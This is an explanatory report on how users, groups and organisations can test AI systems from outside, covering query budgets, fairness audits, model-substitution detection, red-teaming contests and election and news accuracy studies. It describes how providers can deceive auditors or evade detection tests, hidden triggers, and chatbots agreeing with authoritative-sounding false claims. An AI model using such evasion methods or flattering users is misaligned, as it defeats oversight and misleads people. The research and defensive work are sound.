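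Yan and Zhang prove that no other deterministic method can guarantee finishing with fewer queries than theirs. Finding the best query takes too much computation to be practical, so they also give a faster randomised method that needs nearly as few. But both methods require the auditor to know what type of model the company uses and what the population looks like. The loan applicant knows neither, and nobody could list every language model that a chatbot might be running.

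Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, adapted the approach to language models. They train two small models to reproduce the answers received so far. One makes the gap between groups as large as those answers allow, and the other makes it as small as possible. The auditor then asks about the texts on which the two disagree most. The table gives the average number of queries this took to measure a gap in ranking accuracy, compared with random sampling that represents each group:

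| System tested | Permitted error | Chosen queries | Random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector, deliberately biased for the experiment | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector, deliberately biased for the experiment | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing professions from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing professions from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

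The saving was largest for the artificially biased system and the stricter target. The looser target was of little use for GPT-4.1-mini, because the true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045. The method also requires a large collection of labelled texts (about 50,000 in each experiment) and someone who can train models. A patients' association could hire someone to do this work, but few patients could do it themselves.

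Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that auditors may not need to see inside a model to measure unfairness. They trained automated auditors on 1,650 small classifiers, with between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Extra queries and larger auditing models improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internal workings did. The classifiers had only five inputs and used synthetic data, so the relative benefits may differ for a real lender's model.

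### Misleading but consistent answers

These calculations assume that the company answers honestly. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a dishonest company to a nightclub bouncer who turns a customer away because of his skin colour but tells him it is because of his shoes. The customer can check that he is wearing those shoes, but not whether the bouncer lets in other people who wear them.

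Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single decision and its explanation can never reveal that a company is lying about its reasons. The company can always construct a model that makes the same decision on legitimate grounds, and explain that model instead. In their example, a club's decision tree refuses a 62-year-old in disguise but would admit a 49-year-old in the same disguise. A short program removes the question about age from the tree, so the explanation for the refusal mentions only the disguise.

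Two queries can expose the lie if they differ only in the hidden attribute and get different results. But such pairs may be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan trained neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers, then swapped customers' details to see how often the predicted credit risk changed. Swapping sex and marital status, which the data combine into one attribute, changed 0.27% of results. Swapping these along with age, employment and foreign status changed 4.25%. At those rates, a tester would need 1,704 pairs in the first case and 107 in the second for a 99% chance of finding at least one change. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher figures, 2,555 and 160, but these correspond to a 99.9% chance.

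A company could also answer every test query with a model that doesn't discriminate and use the discriminatory one for real decisions. The test results would then be consistent with each other, so testers could detect the switch only by comparing them with evidence from outside the test interface, such as real decisions. If a lender refuses an applicant and her unaltered application then passes the test, she has reason to be suspicious. Many applicants making this comparison would have a better chance of finding a mismatch than one applicant would.

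Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate that in an audit of 400 queries split evenly between two groups, a company can hide one percentage point of unfairness by changing only two answers. Suppose the auditor already knows the true answers to five of the queries, and the company has an 80% chance of not recognising each one as a trap. The auditor's chance of catching a false answer is then 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2/400)⁵, or about 2%.

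Godinot and colleagues propose that the company first commit to its answers on a larger set, say 2,000 cases. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to read 400 of them without revealing which. By their formula, the company would need to change about 220 answers to be 95% sure of hiding the same unfairness, and the five traps would catch that much cheating 37% of the time. The formula is conservative, so fewer changes might be enough. A regulator could impose this procedure, but an individual user couldn't.

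Private knowledge of the right answers also helps. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies auditors who use such knowledge to detect manipulated answers, which works only if the company doesn't know exactly what the auditors know. The clinic has this advantage because the vendor doesn't know the diagnoses for the clinic's old X-rays.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

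Even an honest tester may be studying the wrong model. A company that hosts someone else's model can save money by running a compressed version or a cheaper model under the same name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way for customers to check. The tester asks the hosted service and a trusted copy of the model to continue the same 25 passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each. She counts how many positions in two answers have the same character, and calculates:

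distance = average match within the service + average match within the trusted copy − 2 × average match between them

If two sources run the same model, their answers should match each other as well as answers from a single source do, and the measured distance between the two sets of answers should be close to zero. To see whether chance could explain a larger distance, a user can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets and recalculate it. In simulations with answers split into tokens, the test detected altered models with a median power of 77.4%.

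In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (points of access to a hosted model) at nine companies. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models that Meta had published. Eleven differed from Meta's versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and state that no tested company saw the results before publication.

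A difference doesn't prove that a service is worse, since the company may have added a watermark or changed a setting. The test also requires a trusted copy of the model. A customer can download Llama, but not the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, so she can compare those services only with their own past answers or with another official source.

Cai and colleagues showed how a dishonest host could evade the test. When they replaced only 20% of a large model's answers with those of a compressed version, the test did no better than chance. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method reliably detected a host determined to cheat. They suggested secure hardware that certifies which model is running, though the host has to agree to install it. In their trial, the hardware reduced output by less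 than 3% when the computer handled 64 requests at once.

Detection has since improved. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, allows for ordinary differences in settings, and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. In 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting that a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers. This took 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents. Two older methods, including Gao and colleagues' test, detected none of this substitution in the main comparisons under the same rules. But under typical user settings, the new method never detected an earlier release of the same model hosted by its developer. It also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights.

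Large substitutions are much easier to detect. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 failed an identity check based on the style of their answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. By the formula for comparing two groups, about 16 questions to each service would be enough to detect such a gap. A patient using a cheap app that claims to run a famous model could detect a gap this large in an afternoon if she had questions with known answers.

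### Models that change between tests

Users also need to know when their test results are out of date. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes. At the prices of one OpenAI model, hourly monitoring by this method would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 or more for two older methods. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, revealed these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a cheap alternative for users who see only the answers.

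This kind of alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the advice about a medicine is better or worse. The woman would have to repeat her 300 tests to establish the 1% limit again. She should include new questions, because Yan and Zhang show that a company can switch to a much less fair model after an audit and still give the same answer to every question the auditor asked.

### What queries cannot settle

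Some faults are too rare for random sampling to find reliably. If someone plants a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave on one input in a million, a tester who sends 3,000 random queries has a 0.3% chance of finding it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that testers who see only outputs have to guess which inputs matter, and that their methods have proved unreliable for finding such triggers. These testers also can't examine a model separately from the filters around it, so they may not know whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter that the company could remove. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that results depend heavily on the tester's skill in drawing out a model's abilities.

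Cen and Alur agree that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. But they argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access, because what they observe is definitely the system's own behaviour, and because the same test still works when the company changes the type of model. Brundage and colleagues also consider black-box access the minimum for audits of the most advanced systems, preferably with control over settings such as temperature, and want deeper access for high-stakes questions.

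Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that these positions are compatible. Queries were very useful for measuring unfairness. But the auditor needed access to the model's internal workings to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different input. The loan applicant and the clinic mostly want to know how a system treats particular cases, which queries can show if the company is honest. Someone who suspects deliberate deception needs help from an auditor with more access.

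The table assumes honest answers, independent tests and, for chatbots, a way to recognise a wrong answer. Someone can copy a simple model with far fewer than several thousand queries, so the largest query budgets may suit only pools of users or supervised testers.

| Queries | A system with fixed answers, such as a credit-scoring model | A system with varying answers, such as a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
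| 1 | Would this one change have altered the decision? | Can it give a wrong answer? Only a wrong answer settles this |
| 20 | Which of 20 single changes would have altered the decision? Or, roughly, what are the pass marks on four factors? | Do identical questions get different answers? Is the failure rate below about 14%, if no test fails? |
| 300 | Does changing one attribute, such as sex, alter more than about 2% of decisions? (150 pairs) | Is the failure rate below 1%, if no test fails? Is a host running an altered version of a published model? (often detectable) |
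| Several thousand | Do error rates differ between two groups of realistic applicants, for example 10% against 15% (1,372 queries) or 12% (7,682)? | Is the failure rate below 0.1%, if 3,000 tests all succeed? Do error rates differ between two groups of users? |

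## Experiments and surveys: whether ordinary users find faults and would use the right

These query counts are for a tester who asks sensible questions and recognises a bad answer. Researchers have run several experiments on whether untrained people can do this. Surveys and records of similar rights give some idea of how many people would try.

### Faults that users noticed

In 2020, Twitter users suspected that the site's photo-cropping software favoured white faces over Black ones. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos et al., 2022) describes how they posted test images, built on one another's results and offered counter-evidence. Twitter then ran a larger comparison, published in 2021, which found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people and an 8% difference in favour of women over men. The company stopped cropping most photos automatically. The users were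 right about the direction of the racial bias, but their striking examples were too few to measure its size.

According to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), investigations like this have led major companies to change or withdraw algorithms. But these are the famous cases, and nobody has counted the suspicions that led to no change.

DeVos and colleagues studied 23 people more systematically. In hour-long interviews, participants first ran Google Images searches in which the researchers expected to see bias, such as "librarian", which returned mostly white women. Participants usually spotted the expected bias and often found others. For example, the researchers had noted that wedding pictures showed mostly Western, Christian ceremonies, and several participants pointed out that they also showed no disabled people. Many drew on their own lives. One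 who described herself as plus-size noticed that group pictures showed little variety in body size.

For the next two weeks, participants kept a diary of algorithmic behaviour they thought harmful, and were paid $5 a report, up to $30. They sent in 160 reports, 74 from ordinary internet use and 86 from deliberate searching. Only 84 gave any sign that an algorithm was responsible, 126 explained why the behaviour was harmful, and 77 did both.

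The other 83 reports weren't necessarily false alarms, since the researchers had encouraged people to send in cases they were unsure about. No one established that the 77 were real faults, either. In later workshops, groups of participants chose four reports for a fuller write-up, including a search for "engineers" that returned mainly civil engineers, which seems to do little harm. The sample also favoured people likely to notice bias, because the researchers invited members of marginalised groups first.

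Lam, Gordon and colleagues compared ordinary users with experts more directly in *End-User Audits* (2022). They asked 17 people without technical training to examine Perspective API, a system that publishers use to rate how toxic online comments are. Experts had already audited it. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the researchers' tool, IndieLabel, which kept the work manageable. Each participant rated about 20 comments for toxicity. The tool trained a model on these ratings in about 30 seconds and used it to predict how she would rate a much larger collection. It then showed her where Perspective disagreed with her predicted ratings, so she could pick out examples and write a report. An audit of several topics took about half an hour.

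Participants found the same kinds of problems as the experts had, plus some that earlier audits had underreported. For instance, Perspective missed veiled hate and wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed.

The tool measures a system's disagreement with one person, which isn't always a fault. For example, some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a comment used it as an insult, while others objected to any use. The method suits toxicity, where the system should partly reflect users' opinions. It wouldn't help the woman with the new medicine, because her opinion about a drug interaction doesn't make the chatbot's answer right or wrong.

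Later projects have tried to make this kind of testing available to more people. AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* presents IndieLabel as a web app for end users. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes WeAudit, a system in which users test image generators, discuss what they find and verify one another's reports. In a several-week field study, its users found subtle failures that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and industry practitioners considered the reports good enough to act on.

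### Public contests to break chatbots

Far more people took part in a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023. It was an exercise in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight developers whose models were on trial, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 2,244 participants and 21 challenges. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations in which they believed they had succeeded, and the graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The slides print 45.39%, which doesn't match their own counts.)

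Success depended heavily on the task. ITPro Today reports that graders accepted 76% of attempts to produce faulty maths, 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information. Participants found it much harder to make the chatbots break their own rules. Factual errors matter most to ordinary users, but the contest made them easy to confirm because several challenges accepted only falsehoods that participants could check on Wikipedia. A patient may have no source as convenient.

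The participants held 2,350 conversations trying to extract a hidden credit card number, but only 275 trying to get false information about citizens' rights. People who test for fun or prizes will often pick the most entertaining puzzle, even if other faults would do more harm.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reproduces the main findings of the event's report, says that people who sounded authoritative could get a chatbot to agree with something false. Ordinary users may do the same by accident when they mention what they already believe. If the woman asks, "This painkiller is fine with my medicine, isn't it?", she should also test a neutral version of the question. The challenge used 2023 models, and current ones may be less likely to agree with false claims.

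The 2024 contest was more demanding. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) explains that the organisers moved away from one-off prompts against several models and concentrated on how people report flaws in a single model. The model was OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants produced 200 reports over two days. Reviewers returned most of them at the first stage because the flaw seemed insignificant. The most common problem was that a participant had shown one instance of a known type of failure, without evidence that the model failed systematically. In several other reports, spot checks showed that the data didn't support the argument.

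Many of the reviewers came from the Allen Institute, so the developer had a large say in what counted as a flaw in its own model. But the reviewers' main objection was reasonable, since any chatbot will sometimes fail, and a single failure doesn't show how often it fails.

With coaching, some participants improved quickly. One security engineer first submitted single prompts that got past the model's safeguards, and was frustrated when the reviewers rejected them. After several conversations with the reviewers, he demonstrated more general failures and won $2,350 of the $7,400 that the organisers paid out. The reviewers in effect ran a help desk, giving participants one-to-one feedback. If hackers at a specialist conference needed this much help to produce good evidence, most bank customers and patients would need at least as much.

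While processing the reports, the reviewers also happened to discover that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter in a more permissive way than expected. A test of the model alone would have missed this fault because it lay in the connection between the model and the filter.

### Testing with an AI assistant

Software might help users who lack ideas or time. Park and colleagues gave 71 university students two 12-minute sessions to find faults in a shopping chatbot. Most had never done any red-teaming. They worked alone in one session and with three AI helpers in the other. The helpers suggested questions, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. About half the students had the helpers in the first session and the rest had them in the second, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the sessions.

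| | Without AI helpers | With AI helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 248 | 310 |
| Attempts that the students judged successful | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attempts that the students rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

Even with help, 35 of the 71 students found nothing in either session. Twelve minutes is a short time, though, and someone worried about her own purchase might keep trying for longer.

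The rise in success is also less certain than it looks, because the students decided whether they had found a failure. The helper that looked for failures flagged 275 of the 310 attempts, far more than the 51 that the students counted as successes, and some students complained that it flagged harmless conversations. Using it may have made them more willing to call an answer a failure, and no independent expert judged the conversations to rule this out. Students also submitted 150 of the helper's 160 draft reports unedited, and one admitted to not spending much time thinking about them.

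The suggested questions had a better effect. Questions that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in the session with helpers, compared with 4.4% in the session without helpers. Some students said the suggestions had taught them how to look, although others felt they had begun to copy the suggestions' style. A regulator that wants to help users test could safely offer sample questions, but should be more careful about software that provides the verdict.

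People may need less help in deciding which systems deserve attention. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave 110 people written descriptions of 13 government systems that use algorithms in decisions. Participants' ratings of the risks were in line with experts' severity ratings, but participants who noticed bias didn't always make fixing it a priority. The study shows that ordinary people can judge how serious the risks are, but not whether they can find the faults, because nobody tested a working system.

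### Learning by changing the inputs

The loan applicant would use a test interface to change her income or debt and try to work out how the model treats them, rather than to find as many failures as possible. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues studied a similar situation by showing 199 people different interfaces for understanding an algorithm that makes university admissions decisions. Some people could change an applicant's details and watch the result change. In a comprehension test, this improved people's understanding more than showing them the algorithm's inner workings did, although it took longer.

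Better understanding did not change how much people trusted the algorithm's decisions. That may not be a problem, because an applicant who knows exactly how a model works can still think it unfair. But it means the experiment gives no evidence that people became better at telling when to rely on the algorithm.

Liu, Lai and Tan tested that more directly in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making* (2021). Participants made predictions with an AI system's advice, for example about whether a defendant would reoffend. Some could change the inputs to see how the advice would change. They found the system more useful as a result, but their predictions improved little, and the researchers warn that such tools can reinforce existing biases. Someone who already believes that young defendants are dangerous can lower the defendant's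 age, see the predicted risk go up and feel confirmed, even though the result shows only that the model associates youth with higher risk.

This matters less for the applicant than for a judge or a loan officer. She wants to know what the lender's model does with her data, and she can learn that by changing the inputs, even if the model is wrong about who repays. The danger is greater for the clinic. If staff brighten an X-ray and see the pneumonia score rise, they learn that brightness affects the score, but they still need a confirmed diagnosis to know which score was better.

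*Why am I seeing this* (2024) presents the Privacy Auditing Sandbox, a tool for everyday use that lets web users examine how their personal attributes affect what a site recommends to them. The paper suggests that such tools could make people more engaged and knowledgeable about privacy, and so more likely to demand better conduct from companies.

### What people say they want

Surveys show strong support for being able to check and challenge AI systems. In May 2024, Consumer Reports asked 2,022 American adults about companies that use AI to help decide whom to interview for a job. Of these adults, 83% would want to know what information about them the system had used, and 91% would want a way to correct it if it was wrong. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute gave more than 4,000 people in Britain a list of things that might make them more comfortable with AI. In the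 results, published in 2023, 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision. In a 2025 survey of American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 72% said that independent experts should test the safety of AI systems.

All three surveys used samples meant to represent all adults, so they are a better guide to public opinion than the experiments. But their questions described benefits without drawbacks, and few people would turn down the chance to correct a mistake about themselves. Respondents were not asked whether they would spend half an hour testing a system, and the Gallup question was about testing by experts.

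People who are satisfied with a chatbot may also see little need to test it, and nearly all the health users in Kikuchi and colleagues' survey were satisfied.

### How many people use similar rights

How people use the rights they already have is a better guide to how many would use a right to test AI systems. Americans have been entitled to free copies of their credit reports since the mid-2000s, and in 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated how many people obtained a copy each year. A 2019 Eurobarometer survey asked about 27,000 people in the EU whether they had used their right to access their personal data. YouTube has published figures on appeals against its removal of videos, and the health research organisation KFF has published figures on appeals against denied claims for insurance plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the US government's marketplace.

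| Right | How many used it | What happened when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a credit report (US, 2012) | Fewer than one in five people a year | Not recorded in this estimate |
| Access personal data (EU, 2019) | 18% said they had done so | Not asked |
| Appeal against removal of a video (YouTube, April to June 2020) | Fewer than 3% of removals | YouTube restored about half of the videos |
| Appeal against a denied health insurance claim (HealthCare.gov, 2023) | Fewer than 1% of denials of in-network claims | Insurers reversed 44% of the decisions |

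The first two figures count people and the others count decisions, so they aren't directly comparable. Some people who told Eurobarometer they had accessed their data may only have looked at their account settings. Many of the removed videos were probably spam, whose owners had no grounds for appeal. Even so, the figures suggest that a right to test would not be widely used. Fewer than one in a hundred insurance denials led to an appeal, although a denial can cost the patient a lot of money and an appeal requires less skill than testing a model.

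People can leave a right unused even when there are faults to find. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 Americans reviewed their credit reports with a researcher's help, and about a quarter identified an error that might affect their score. Most people who never ask for their reports don't know whether theirs contain such errors. The success rates in the table are also high, but they overstate the share of all decisions that were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

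A right to test could be useful even if only 1% of people used it. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applicants, and 1,000 of them each use Stewart's 50 queries to run 25 paired tests of the same attribute. If each person's results are as similar to one another as in the earlier pooling example, the 25,000 pairs provide as much information as about 7,350 independent ones, and fewer than 300 were needed to detect a five-point gap. The 1,000 would need somewhere to pool their results, and because people who suspect unfair treatment are the most likely to test, the pooled result might not hold for everyone the lender refused.

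None of these figures covers organisations. A clinic about to buy an X-ray tool has more at stake than someone with a free chatbot account, and its staff can test it during working hours.

### Testing through a group or an AI agent

Consumer groups could provide the help that the DEF CON participants needed, and could also collect the results. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system through which a community gathers its members' real conversations with chatbots, along with what each person was trying to do and whether she thought it worked. Members don't have to design tests, and the conversations show how chatbots perform on the questions people really ask. But members may not notice when a confident answer is wrong, so a patients' association, for example, could have a pharmacist check a sample.

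A group that only ran its own tests would miss some problems. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) notes that in many audits researchers simulate how someone might use a chatbot, and argues that these audits can miss harms that emerge as a person interacts with a personalised tool. If the woman's chatbot remembers months of conversation about her health, it may answer her differently from the way it answers a pharmacist with a new account. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) notes that companies often recruit user testers through crowdworking platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay, and that this may not produce the best results. An association whose members take the drug can recruit more suitable testers from among them.

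The woman could also delegate the work to her own AI agent, which could put 300 versions of her question to the chatbot overnight. Her lack of time would then no longer be an objection. But the agent would have to mark the answers, and if it relies on its own knowledge of medicine, it may share the chatbot's mistakes. In Park and colleagues' study, both the chatbot and the helpers ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and practitioners interviewed for the study worried that an AI auditor may reproduce its own blind spots. She would do better to use an agent from a different developer and have it mark the answers against the leaflet from the medicine's box.

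An agent would suit the loan applicant better, provided she had a test interface. It wouldn't need to know the right answers, because it would only compare the scores the lender's model gave to different versions of her application. It could also plan her 50 queries efficiently. The main risk for either woman is that she would accept the agent's conclusions as readily as the students accepted their drafted reports. The agent should therefore give her the full list of queries and outputs, so that she or an adviser can read the few that matter most.

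## Field tests of products on sale: what testers in the user's position have found

An association that tests products for its members can ask the company for access, or it can sign up like any other customer without saying who it is. Consumer Reports buys anonymously. It spends more than $30 million a year on the products it tests, and its shoppers haggle for cars and pay the retail price. In *Test AI, Against What?*, Delicia Hand recalls a dealer who admitted that he would have treated the customer differently if he had known the car was going to Consumer Reports.

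### Testing from the customer's seat

Hand, a senior director at Consumer Reports, wants people to test financial AI in the same way. At present a bank validates its own model, a vendor vouches for its own product, an auditor works within limits set by the firm that hired it, and government examiners announce their visits. The company knows who all these testers are. Consumer Reports' staff instead test without anyone at the company knowing which account is theirs. They download the app, open an account, move small sums through it and read what the app tells them when something goes wrong.

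Hand illustrates what this can reveal with the example of a woman who applies for a car loan in her bank's app. The app rejects her application within seconds, giving her credit profile as the reason. She doesn't learn which part of the profile was the problem, or that she can dispute wrong information or ask for a person to review the decision. The model may have scored her correctly, so an expert who examined only the model could miss these omissions.

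Hand concedes that many banks review their refusal notices and check their lending for unfairness. But she points out that the model risk guidance US banking agencies issued in April 2026 is about losses and errors that hurt the bank, and leaves out generative AI.

A tester also needs to know what counts as a failure. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Finance AI Standard*, published in 2026, sets out nine principles for financial products: security, privacy, transparency, honesty, reliability, consumer control, loyalty, fairness and a "duty of vigor". Loyalty means the AI works for the customer, not the company. Vigor means it actively looks after the customer's interests, for example by telling the woman in the app about her right to dispute the data. Each principle comes with criteria and evaluation procedures that banks, regulators and other testers can use. The standard is a plan for testing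 and doesn't rate any product.

Consumer Reports' eighth principle, *Fairness and Nondiscrimination*, calls for tests using made-up customers with identical finances who differ in a characteristic such as race. A product should also give these customers the same amount of encouragement and the same warnings. An outsider could try this on a bank's chatbot by asking for advice under two names. She could not check other criteria, such as whether the company keeps tamper-resistant records of its decisions. She also could not honestly submit real loan applications for made-up customers, so the lender would have to run that test itself or provide a test interface.

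The fairness criteria also go further than US credit law. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B to remove liability for disparate impact, effective 21 July. If a test now shows that a lender's model puts black applicants at a disadvantage through their postcodes, an applicant can't win under federal credit law on that effect alone. As Consumer Reports points out, the result could still help show that the lender used postcodes as a pretext for intentional discrimination, which remains unlawful, and some state laws still cover disparate impact.

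### What chatbots told voters

Voting rules suit this kind of test because officials publish the right answers. People also rely on chatbots for information about these rules. On Election Day in November 2026, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting (Anthropic, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, 2026), compared with about 0.51% in an earlier week (Anthropic, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026).

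Several groups tested chatbots on election questions before the vote. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) compares two rounds of questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a test of four chatbots by the company Forum AI.

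| Tester | Date | Election answers with wrong or outdated information |
|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | 8.2% for ChatGPT, 6.9% for Google |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | 0% for both |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Nearly 36% had at least one factual error |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | June 2026 | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |

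These rates differ so much partly because the testers asked different questions and marked the answers differently. De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes errors more likely. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions, about topics such as registration and postal voting, and five that contained a misleading claim. They asked every question once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. They compiled a full correct answer to each ordinary question from official sources before they began marking the responses to those questions.

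Of the ordinary English answers, 12% were wrong or outdated, and another 16% left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. Meta's chatbot twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The chatbots did better with the misleading claims, and none endorsed more than 4% of them.

Results varied by chatbot and language. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer to 89% of the ordinary English questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to 64%. With 150 answers each, chance could move GPT-5.5's score by about five percentage points either way and Sonnet's by about eight, so the gap between them is too large to be luck. The two-point gap between Sonnet and xAI's Grok, at 66%, could easily be chance. The chatbots did worse in Spanish, which a tester who spoke only English would have missed. Across all six, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55%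 in Spanish. GPT-5.5 lost only about seven percentage points, while Meta's Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini each lost more than 20.

States United's zero should be read with care because Google began to answer many election questions with a bare list of links in early February 2026, partway through the second round. At least 79 of the round's 402 responses were such lists, which contain no statements to mark wrong. ChatGPT's improvement doesn't have this problem, but the second round covered three states instead of six. ChatGPT also left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. States United counted these answers as incomplete, not inaccurate, though a voter who trusted one might not learn that a candidate was running.

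### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest tests of this kind, which covered news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. They chose the questions from ones audiences had asked, and used the free consumer versions of the assistants because most people do. Journalists then judged 2,709 answers from May and June 2025.

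They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, though not always a false claim. The most common fault, in 31% of answers, was sourcing, such as a link that didn't support the claim next to it. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20%. Gemini did much worse than the others, with a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

Results varied widely by type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. Unlike the overall rate, a result like this could help a reader decide when to check an answer.

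The journalists knew the stories well, but they also worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their content. That interest might have made them stricter about sourcing than ordinary readers would be. It is less likely to explain the accuracy problems, since a figure such as a death toll is either right or wrong.

The BBC had run a smaller test before, and the share of answers with significant problems in its own results fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The assistants had probably improved, but the second round used free versions, so the two rounds may not be comparable. When the EBU published the results, it wrote that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*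 (2026). Developers have replaced the models several times since the tests, so the figures are a poor guide to the assistants people use now.

### A hospital checks its sepsis alarm

Organisations that buy AI can test it on their own cases. The best-known example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

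They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alarm threshold the hospital had chosen, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model caught 843 of the sepsis cases, or 33%. It would have raised an alarm in 6,971 stays altogether, so about seven out of eight alarms were false.

Epic had reported a higher AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic's figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, and Michigan's was 0.63. Timing may explain much of the gap. When Wong and colleagues included scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, but a warning is much less useful by then.

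Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before it uses the model. Even so, the news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Local training may make the model more accurate, but it also makes one hospital's results less applicable to another's version, so each hospital has more reason to run its own test.

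A later Michigan study suggests that such a test should check how well a model predicts sepsis before doctors act on a suspected infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) again studied Epic's original model. The model's AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.53 with only the scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model had apparently learned a good deal from what doctors did once they suspected an infection.

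Many hospitals still don't check their predictive models for accuracy or bias. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, of which 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had looked for bias.

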